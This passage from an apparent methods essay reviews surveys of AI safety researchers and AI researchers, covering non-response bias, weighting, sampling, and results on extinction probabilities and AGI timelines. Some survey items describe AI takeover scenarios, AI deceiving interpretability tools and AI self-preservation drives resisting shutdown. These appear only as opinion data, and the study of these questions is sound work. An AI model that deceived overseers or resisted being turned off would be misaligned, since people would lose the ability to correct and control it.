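Investigators can also check for bias by comparing people who answered at once with people who needed several reminders. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, invitations got response rates of 8–9% before repeated reminders, which brought the usual total to about 17%. If the late responders were less worried than the early ones, the non-responders might be less worried still. This assumes that everyone lies on one scale from eager to reluctant. But a busy researcher may answer the fourth email, while someone who considers the subject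 nonsense will probably ignore them all. A difference between early and late responders is therefore a useful warning that non-responders may differ too, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that they don't.

Response rates also affect comparisons over time. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the rate for AI Impacts fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Part of any change in opinion between the two rounds could be due to a change in who answered.

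### Comparing responders with the list, and weighting

Investigators can use public information to compare people who answered a survey with those who didn't, and several surveys of AI researchers have found similar differences between the two groups. In the 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), responders had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for non-responders, and had far fewer citations. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) found that responders had a lower h-index (a measure of output and citations) than 446 non-responders and more often worked at universities. In a 2023 survey, people in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

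In the later journal version of the 2023 study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues say most groups responded at similar rates, which seems to overstate the similarity given the figure for industry. That difference probably had little effect on their main result, because the median probability of an extinction-like outcome was 5% in both industry and academia. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, and those who had studied there gave a median of 10%, so correcting that imbalance would make the sample look more worried.

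All these comparisons are limited because they use only public traits, and two people with the same job and citation count can disagree completely about AI. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans with AI. Those who said they probably would had a more favourable attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (averages of 3.63 and 3.13). The two groups did not differ in education, so comparing education alone would have missed the difference in attitude.

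Researchers can sometimes check survey answers directly against records. *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness in Remote Collaboration* (2021) compared answers to a company's survey about online meetings, which had a 27% response rate, with the company's technical records of all its meetings. The answers and records differed in, for example, the number of participants and the use of video. Nobody has comparable records of what AI safety researchers believe. The closest substitute may be public behaviour, such as whether responders had signed open letters about AI risk more often than non-responders.

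Researchers use weighting to try to correct a known imbalance by counting some answers more than others. If 100 of the 600 university people on a list reply, and 25 of the 400 company people do, each university reply represents 6 people and each company reply represents 16. If 80% of the university responders and 60% of the company responders agree with a statement, the unweighted result is 76% and the weighted one is 72%.

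The correction works if, within each group, the people who answered resemble the people who didn't. If only half of the non-responders in each group agree, the true figure is about 53%, and weighting has removed 4 points of a 23-point error. Weighting also reduces precision somewhat, since these 125 weighted answers contain about as much information as 100 unweighted ones.

Weighting also requires knowing the size of each group. The counts of safety staff at Anthropic mentioned earlier were 40 and 119, so one Anthropic reply could represent nearly three times as many people under the second count as under the first. Weighting can't represent a group in which nobody answered. *Big Picture AI Safety* had no interviewees from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) because none were available, although many interviewees criticised that organisation.

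### Recruiting through colleagues

Respondent-driven sampling is a method for populations that have no list, such as people who inject drugs. Applied to AI safety, it would work like this:

1. The investigator surveys a few initial participants, called seeds, from different parts of the field.
2. Each seed gets a small number of coupons, perhaps three, to pass on to other safety researchers.
3. Those who use the coupons take the survey and get coupons of their own, and the process continues for several waves. The investigator records who recruited whom.
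4. Each participant reports how many safety researchers they know. This number, d, determines their weight, because people with many colleagues are more likely to receive a coupon.

The estimated share who agree is the sum of 1/d over the participants who agree, divided by the sum of 1/d over all participants, where d is the number of colleagues a participant knows. If 60 participants agree and know 30 colleagues each, while 40 disagree and know 10 each, the two sums are 2 and 6. The estimate is 33%, even though 60% of the sample agreed.

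This correction depends on participants knowing d and reporting it accurately. They must also choose recipients at random from their colleagues, who must know them in return. A path must connect any two people in the field, and the chains must be long enough that the choice of seeds stops mattering.

The last condition is difficult to meet in a clustered field. Navaie's summary refers to close-knit networks, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the field's course as heavily influenced by effective altruism. If two groups of equal size pass 95% of their coupons to their own members, and all the seeds come from one group, that group will still make up about 80% of the people recruited in the fifth wave, instead of 50%. More waves would help, but the field may be too small for them. One seed can lead to 363 recruits in five waves and the sixth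 could require 729 more, while McAleese estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents.

Choosing seeds from both groups would reduce the problem, although the balance of the sample would then depend partly on how many seeds the investigator chose from each. The method is still better than letting people forward a link freely, because the investigator has a record of the chains and can see whether they ever crossed between the groups.

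### Sponsors, anonymity and the wish to seem reasonable

The organisation behind a survey can affect who answers it and what they say. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with various combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford's and MIRI's, and found no systematic difference in response rates. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Response rates could also be equal even if different people responded, since a MIRI logo might attract some worried researchers and put off the same number of sceptics. To find out, an investigator would have to assign the logos at random and compare the answers from each group.

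Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought his respondents might have given higher probabilities because they knew he considered the risk high. This is probably a greater danger in a small field, where many respondents will know the person asking.

Sponsors may influence the questions as well. AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers therefore suggested the movement had influenced how the questions on existential risk were framed. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money goes on payments intended to reduce bias. This reasonably answers an accusation of deliberate distortion, but it doesn't settle whether people who share their funders' concerns are more likely to think of certain questions.

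People may also hide views that seem extreme. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, claims that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. This is one person's account, and it concerns press statements, not surveys. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, however, told Palisade on camera that the chance of extinction was at least 10%. In a group where most people are worried, sceptics might instead feel pressure to stay quiet.

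Anonymity should make it easier for respondents to be candid, but it removes information that investigators need for other checks. *Expert Survey* was anonymous, so its organisers could not confirm whether experts had favoured their own research areas. As a compromise, investigators could record only broad traits, such as type of employer and years of experience, and store names separately from the answers.

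For a particularly sensitive question, the investigator can ask each person to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. If 80% answer "yes", about 50 points come from heads and the other 30 from the half who told the truth, so about 60% hold the view. Nobody can tell whether an individual's "yes" was prompted by the coin or was a truthful answer, but the method needs more than two and a half times as many respondents as a direct question to reach the same precision, which is difficult in a field as small as AI safety.

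## Surveys of AI safety researchers themselves

Surveys of AI experts in general, such as Field's, reach few AI safety researchers. At least five surveys between 2020 and 2026 targeted safety researchers specifically. Their organisers recruited respondents through contacts at research organisations, forum posts and a conference guest list. None used a random sample, and much of the debate that followed was about who had responded.

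### How likely a catastrophe is, and how it would happen

In a two-question survey in May 2021, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI passed the survey on to colleagues. Of about 117 people, 44 (38%) answered. The median answers to the two questions were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

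These averages depend heavily on where the respondents worked. On the second question, the five people who named MIRI as their employer gave a mean of 80%, while those from OpenAI gave about 21%. Nobody named DeepMind. Without the five MIRI respondents, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%, and it might fall further without any MIRI staff among the 17 people who named no employer. Bensinger ran the survey partly because he suspected that the choice of organisations would make a large difference. The data support his suspicion, although the groups are tiny.

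Respondents also read the questions differently. One answered 50% to the second question but added that 15% would be closer on a narrower reading that excluded futures where AI never becomes very advanced. Readers later argued about the word "drastically". Bensinger would have counted losing a tenth of the future's potential value as drastic, but one reader thought most people would require losing the vast majority of it. Bensinger replied that many catastrophe scenarios are so extreme that the threshold hardly matters, but agreed that a number in the question would have helped.

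Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in August 2020 for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They invited 135 people, mostly at safety and governance organisations, and 75 (56%) answered. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and their mean estimate was 23%. It is odd that these figures were not higher than Bensinger's, because Clarke and colleagues' definition included deliberate misuse, which his second question left out.

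Part of the gap comes from the share of respondents who worked at MIRI. Only one of the 43 people who told Clarke and colleagues where they worked was at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. But without MIRI staff and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's median is still 26%. The answer format may have contributed too. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger thought people would infer from such a list that low answers are normal. This is plausible and would be easy to test by giving half the respondents the list and the other half an empty box.

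The main aim of the 2020 survey was to find out how researchers thought a catastrophe would happen. Respondents had to suppose that an AI catastrophe had occurred and then give a probability to each of these explanations:

1. A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
2. Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people lose control of them.
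3. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses influence over the future.
4. Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
5. Someone misuses AI on purpose.
6. Something else happens.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the first five scenarios and 20% for "something else". Despite these similar medians, few respondents can have thought the scenarios about equally likely, because 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, well below an even share of 17%, and 64% gave at least three scenarios that little. Every scenario also received 70% or more from at least one respondent.

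Clarke and colleagues measured the disagreement by the average distance between individual answers and the mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points depending on the scenario. They compared this with complete polarisation, in which respondents split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different scenario. The mean for every scenario would then be about 17%, with one sixth of the answers 83 points above it and the rest 17 points below, for an average distance of 28 points. The actual distances were about a third to two thirds of that. However, respondents weren't entrenched in their views, as their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

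This is some of the most direct evidence on Haas's criterion of shared causal beliefs, and it counts against the field having met that criterion in 2020. Respondents gave the first three scenarios, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control, a median combined probability of only 50%. Opinions were also changing. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the first scenario, the one most people associate with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may only have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

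Commenters objected mainly to the definition of a catastrophe "due to AI", which covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. Another complained that the question combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, which call for opposite remedies. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had intended to include both and should have said so in the instructions. They guessed that most participants hadn't thought of this. They added that they wanted to know what researchers thought would go wrong, not what anyone should do about it. That is a fair answer to the objection about remedies, but some of the disagreement in the results could still come from participants thinking about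 different sets of catastrophes.

### Whether the field is on track

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) of AE Studio, a for-profit company, sought a general picture of alignment researchers, including their personalities and moral values. They recruited almost all of their roughly 125 respondents with a post on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers read. For each respondent with a current research grant, AE Studio donated $40 to a safety organisation that the respondent chose from a list. It made this donation for 93 people, about three quarters of the sample.

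Respondents rated statements on a five-point Likert scale, and each statement came in two forms. The first expressed the respondent's own belief, such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment", and the second attributed the same belief to the alignment community as a whole. The second form measures perceived agreement, which is what members of a group think the others believe.

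Most respondents did not think that alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI arrived, or that current projects covered the range of plausible approaches. AE Studio later wrote in an open letter that fewer than one in ten respondents expected today's methods to succeed. It called them "top alignment researchers", a generous description because they were recruited through an open invitation on a forum.

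AE Studio works on what it calls neglected approaches to alignment. Berg and colleagues were open about this interest and took the result as a reason to look for more such approaches. That inference is less well supported than the finding itself, because researchers can think current methods will fail without expecting neglected ones to do better. Respondents were also fairly optimistic that the field would make significant progress before AGI. The two answers are compatible, since a field can make significant progress on a problem without solving it in time.

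Respondents accurately predicted their colleagues' views on some subjects, including how they ranked research approaches. They were keenest on evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). Next came practical methods, such as removing deception from a model or editing it, then plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves, and finally theoretical work. MATS, the fellowship programme, commented that its mentors and its applicants for summer 2024 had similar preferences, which gives the result some outside support.

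They did much worse on other questions:

| Subject | What respondents tended to think | What they thought the community believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI within five years | Not expected | Expected |
| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Fairly optimistic | Much less optimistic |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |

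The row on capabilities is based on two statements: that alignment and capabilities work are "mutually exclusive goals", and that nobody should do alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities. Two respondents told AE Studio that they found these statements unclear. The second is also so strict that a researcher could reject it and still worry a great deal about speeding up AI.

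More than 60% of respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". A reader objected that this combines two questions. Berg accepted that the item couldn't distinguish support for a full pause from support for a slowdown, but said he had only wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. The item serves that purpose, but it can't show that most alignment researchers favour a pause, because everyone who agreed might have had only a slowdown in mind.

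The survey is unusual in having data on moral values, another of Haas's criteria. Respondents scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion. Their scores on liberty, meaning resistance to government control, were spread around the middle of the scale. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. Liberty was the trait that best predicted support for a pause or slowdown. So alignment researchers may have similar moral motives for worrying about AI but disagree about what governments should be allowed to do about it.

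#### Was it a junior sample?

In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the post that also covers a sister survey of about 250 effective altruists, one reader criticised the sample. This reader had abandoned the questionnaire because it was long and had compulsory questions that the reader didn't want to answer. The reader guessed that the people who finished it were more junior, less involved in the field and more willing to spend time on a survey, and expected that the leaders among them mostly ran small or informal organisations.

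AE Studio replied that the respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. About 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. AE Studio also argued that a $40 donation for 15 minutes' work amounted to $160 an hour. That rate may be too high. AE Studio told invitees the survey would take 10–15 minutes, but one respondent who timed it took 30 minutes, including the optional written answers, which works out to $80 an hour.

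The reply shows that most respondents were working researchers, but it doesn't show that they were senior. The list of employers shows only that at least one respondent came from each. Google DeepMind and MIRI aren't on it, but respondents could leave their employer out. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two or more years in the field. Of the 93 donations, 63 went to MATS and AI Safety Camp, which both train newcomers, though senior researchers might choose them too.

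Some evidence suggests the opposite. In the sample, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and there were about nine men for every woman. At MATS in winter 2023–24, there were four men per woman among the trainees and 12 among the mentors, so the sample's gender ratio was closer to that of the mentors. On balance, the respondents were probably younger than the field as a whole, but the field is also young, and nobody has good enough records to say how large the difference was.

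Berg and colleagues report that stricter inclusion rules did not significantly change their main results. This suggests that inexperienced respondents did not distort the results much, but stricter rules can't correct for the missing answers of senior researchers who never opened the form or closed it halfway through.

The sister survey gives another reason to be cautious about recruiting through forums. It suggested that effective altruists considered AI risk less promising to work on than global health or animal welfare. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* called this "over-stated", because much larger samples had put AI risk nearly level with global poverty and well ahead of animal welfare. The commenter added that highly engaged members gave more priority to long-term causes. No similarly large survey of alignment researchers exists to check AE Studio's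 results for that group.

Opinion may also have changed since 2024. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, as saying that models trained on human data now understand human values "fairly innately". The article also notes that progress has been more incremental than some people feared, which gives researchers a chance to correct mistakes. A new survey that repeated the statement about being on track would show whether such views are common.

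### What the field's leaders want more of

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people about to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The published results cover the 59 guests who agreed to share their answers. The organisers acknowledged that both the selection of guests and this consent requirement were sources of bias.

The guests' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34.1%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people, or 15%, gave 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, so answers could include other causes, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, which one guest brought up. The term "disempowerment" was also ambiguous. One guest didn't count futures in which considered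 human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

Guests who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). With so few people it is also imprecise. The usual method for calculating its margin of error converts r to a quantity whose sampling error is easier to describe:

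z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = −0.255

The standard error of z is 1 / √(n − 3), which for n = 59 is 1 / √56, or 0.134. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z of −0.517 to 0.006. Converting these limits back to r gives a 95% interval of about −0.48 to 0.01. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly substantial link and, barely, with no link. The interval also assumes that the guests were a random sample of some larger group, which they weren't.

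The survey's other main question was where the community working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources "on the current margin". The clearest preference was for more work on the risk of AI-assisted human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 guests, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more work on this, and the average was +0.78 on a scale from −2 to +2. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14. Guests who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this problem, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

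The organisers considered the slightly negative score perhaps the most surprising result for such an audience. A commenter suggested that some guests may have imagined a larger total budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one thing means less for another. Guests who imagined a fixed budget could think misaligned AI is the most important problem and still want less spent on it, if it already gets a large share. The same caution applies to the guests' choice of up to three sub-fields that should get significantly more resources. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy work.

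The same commenter's more serious complaint was that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they belonged to one cluster of ideas, had them read memos by central members of that cluster, then polled them and presented the results as what leaders of the field think. Several widely read memos had argued for paying more attention to the risk of humans using AI to take over. The commenter estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

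The organiser who replied accepted that the agenda and some popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some guests answered after reading them. But the organiser thought many had probably answered before engaging with the memos, and said that guests' own votes had soon determined which memos were prominent. Many guests would also have thought about these questions long before the event. These points are plausible. If the organisers know when each guest answered, they could partly check them by comparing guests who answered before the memos appeared with those who answered afterwards.

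The other half of the complaint is about who was invited, which the timing of the answers doesn't affect. The organiser conceded that an event about existential risk selects people who care about existential risk. Another commenter replied that this missed the point, since several groups care about it and disagree with one another. The commenter listed the circles around MIRI, Pause AI, academic machine learning and Anthropic, as well as people who study the social and political side of AI safety. One guest estimated that about two and a half of these five had decent representation. If the 30% estimate were right and only 40% of everyone else wanted more work on human takeover (an invented figure), the figure for the whole field would be 0.3 × 73 + 0.7 × 40, or about 50%, so a strong preference at the summit could coexist with an even split across the field.

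### A panel of researchers and a forum vote

In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked a panel of researchers to respond privately to 14 statements on an 11-point scale. It then opened those statements, plus one more, to anyone on the Effective Altruism Forum and advertised the poll on LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten. CaML reports 1,444 votes, an average of about 96 per statement. It lists 14 panellists, although its earlier call for votes mentioned 15.

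Among the voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, but the panel's average was only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought that interpretability would keep working if developers took reasonable precautions in training, while another expected an arms race between the tools and the AIs.

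The two figures can't be compared directly, because one is a percentage and the other is an average, so on their own they don't show that experts are less sure than amateurs. For example, if ten panellists had answered +2, two −3 and two −4, the average and spread would be the same, and 71% of the panel would have agreed. However, CaML, which had the individual answers, described the panel as "more evenly split" than the voters. Even if the 14 panellists had been a random sample of researchers, the average for all researchers could plausibly be anywhere from −1.1 to +1.9.

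The voters also had explanations that the panellists lacked, because CaML added clarifications to the statements after hearing from the panel. The voters could read one another's comments too, and one changed an answer considerably after learning from a comment what CaML had meant. This probably improved that answer, but sharing comments makes the votes less independent.

Howie Lempel objected to the panel's membership. He counted about five of the 14 members as mainly researchers on animal welfare or digital sentience. Another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more seemed unusually concerned with suffering. Together they made up about half the panel, and Lempel doubted that anyone would say half of the core researchers in alignment work on such subjects. He also thought CaML should have put its own warning about the panel earlier in its report. CaML agreed that this was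 fair and offered to move the warning to the top, but it defended including people who had thought deeply about suffering.

Lempel's objection matters a great deal for some of the results. The panel and the voters differed most over whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risks. The panel leaned towards yes (+1.2) and the voters towards no (−1.2), largely as expected from how CaML chose the panel. The objection matters less for the question about interpretability, which has no obvious connection with animal welfare. Both groups doubted that research on s-risks was on track, and only three of 73 voters thought it was. This agreement is more informative, because a panel that favours such work has no clear motive to say it is going badly.

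The statement with the most support, with 89% of voters agreeing, was that alignment should promote compassion in AI systems alongside honesty and harmlessness. It is also the statement closest to CaML's mission, and the panel never saw it. A commenter who disagreed with it pointed out that people can interpret "compassion" in more or less paternalistic ways.

One reader declined to take part because they found the statements too vague. For the statement that benchmarks will become useless, the reader wanted to know which benchmarks, by when and how useless. Their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. CaML replied that more precise questions might be less accessible. The instructions added to the ambiguity by telling voters to treat their percentage of agreement as their credence in the statement, because someone who is 60% sure that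 a claim is true may not think of that as mild agreement. A vote in the middle could also mean either a considered neutral view or no idea, and CaML could tell these apart only through the comments.

### What recurs across the samples

Three of the surveys asked for an overall probability of something terrible, but no two of them asked the same question.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
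| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided | None | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Drastic loss of future value because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
| Summit guests, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

In all three, the mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Responses to Bensinger's second question included both 2% and 96%, and the summit's range was almost as wide. Such wide disagreement has appeared despite changes in the wording, the frame and the year, which makes it one of the better-supported findings about the field.

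Concern about risks besides misaligned AI also appears in both years. In 2020, the typical respondent assigned half of the probability to scenarios other than the three in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control. In 2026, most of the summit's guests wanted more attention given to people who might use AI to seize power. The memos may have inflated the 2026 result, but they can't have affected the 2020 one.

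Expectations about AGI are less settled than they may look. Most of AE Studio's respondents in 2024 did not expect it within five years, and about three quarters of the summit's guests in 2026 gave 2031 or later as the year by which it would have a 50% chance of arriving. The summit's question covered systems that could do more than 90% of all jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. One guest said the answer would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

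Views on priorities are harder to compare because the surveys asked different questions. AE Studio's respondents judged which technical approaches were promising, and ranked evaluations and interpretability highest. The summit's guests judged where more money and people would help most, and placed technical research as a whole near the bottom. These results needn't conflict, since researchers who find interpretability promising may well think it has enough staff.

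The five surveys are also not fully independent. Bensinger's survey and the one by Clarke and colleagues both recruited from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the same two university institutes. AE Studio and CaML both relied on forums with overlapping readers, and Berg, who ran the AE Studio survey, later sat on CaML's panel. Some people may have answered several of the surveys, so a view that recurs could partly be the same people repeating it. The median rose from 10% in 2020 to 25% in 2026, but the question, the deadline and the respondents all changed, so the rise is not evidence that AI safety researchers have become more worried.

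## Surveys of the wider AI research profession

To find which beliefs set AI safety researchers apart, an investigator also needs to survey other people who work in AI. In a large survey from December 2024, for example, 72% of AI researchers in general wanted more safety research, so even if 90% of safety researchers wanted it, the belief would not be peculiar to them.

### Safety researchers beside academics and engineers

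Field put the same nine statements to both groups. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and fellows of ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship he was attending.

The statements came from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, conducted with AI experts. Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections to AI safety, then turned the top nine into claims for respondents to rate. The table gives the average agreement out of 5, starting with the statement on which safety researchers and academics differed most.

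| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
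| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The gaps were smallest on two points. Academics and engineers were no more inclined than safety researchers to call safety work a waste of time. They also expected AI to have drives for self-preservation nearly as much, although that idea is close to instrumental convergence, which Field describes as broadly accepted among safety researchers. The groups differed much more over whether people could still switch off an AI with these drives. A questionnaire that covered only the drives would have missed most of this difference in causal beliefs.

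Field's two clusters of belief, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent", don't coincide with occupation. Safety researchers leaned towards the "agent" view, but 51% of the whole sample expected AI to have self-preservation drives, and safety researchers were far too few to account for that. Respondents with the "tool" view tended to want AGI sooner and to know less of the safety literature.

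Field's occupation figures confirm that the safety group was small. He reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% were something else. The 66.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of his 111 respondents, but counts of 57, 14, 8 and 7 out of 86 people reproduce all four percentages. The industry group's average ratings of the statements also fit 14 people, but the safety researchers' averages fit seven, so one of the eight probably didn't rate the statements.

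Although there were only seven safety researchers, their answers were strikingly uniform. Their ratings of the statement about turning AIs off must add up to 9, which is possible only if at least five of them strongly disagreed and nobody agreed. Likewise, at least five strongly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned. This uniformity is unlikely to be due to chance in who responded. But most of the seven came from the ERA fellowship, whose fellows had presumably read and discussed some of the same material, so a wider sample could well be less uniform.

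Field also underplays how much the groups differ on the possible moral status of AIs. Safety researchers rated this belief a full point higher than academics did, but he writes that it has similar support across the groups.

#### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But those who knew the term probably included the safety researchers. About 23% of respondents knew it, or 20 to 26 people depending on how many answered. If seven of them were the safety researchers, none of whom agreed, excluding those seven would raise agreement among people who knew the term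 to about 22% and narrow the gap from 26 percentage points to about 19.

Field also ran an experiment that bears on this explanation. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not distinguish the effect from chance. He takes this as a sign that the two world views are robust. That seems too strong, because only 87 people continued after the reading, or about 22 per passage, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes is a weak test of the effect of familiarity with a literature.

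### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts surveys a much larger comparison group, researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier rounds. The last column below gives the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

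| Round | Venues | Respondents | 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake. The median probability respondents gave for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%.

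The rise in the median from 5% to 10% may reflect only a modest shift in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question's wording, according to figures IFLScience quotes from the study. (The quoted wording is "greater than 10 percent", but if 51.4% had answered above 10% to one version, its median would have been above 10%, and no version's was.) In the latest round, 51% gave at least 10% across all versions of the question. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

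Respondents in December 2024 also disagreed widely about the probability of catastrophe. A quarter put it at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites these quartiles as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair about the probability of catastrophe but too broad a claim about the profession, given the 72% who wanted more safety research.

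When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Only 9% wanted a much slower pace, up from 5% in the previous round. In AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, more than 60% supported "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI development. The questions differ, and AE Studio's respondents were volunteers from a forum, but the gap is so wide that support for a drastic slowdown is a good candidate for a belief that distinguishes safety researchers from the wider profession.

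Some safety researchers publish at these venues, so the comparison group overlaps with the safety field. This probably matters little. Even if the tenth of 2023 respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines were all safety researchers, and their mean was 34%, like that of guests at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the mean for everyone else would be about 14% instead of 16%. Coverage of the leading AI companies is a more serious problem. AI Impacts thinks their researchers are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from.

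#### The accusation of alarmism

Some critics think the design of these surveys produces alarming numbers. Besides the complaint about funding from effective altruists, Scientific American objected to how AI Impacts framed its extinction question. It also reported the view that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes AI Impacts as focused on existential risk and argues that the group treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The paper also argues that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are.

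Grace answers in the AI Impacts FAQ that half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She collected them because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and she says the answers disprove this. She is right, since even a rough guess of 5% is enough to disprove it. But her reply doesn't settle whether respondents would have thought of extinction unprompted.

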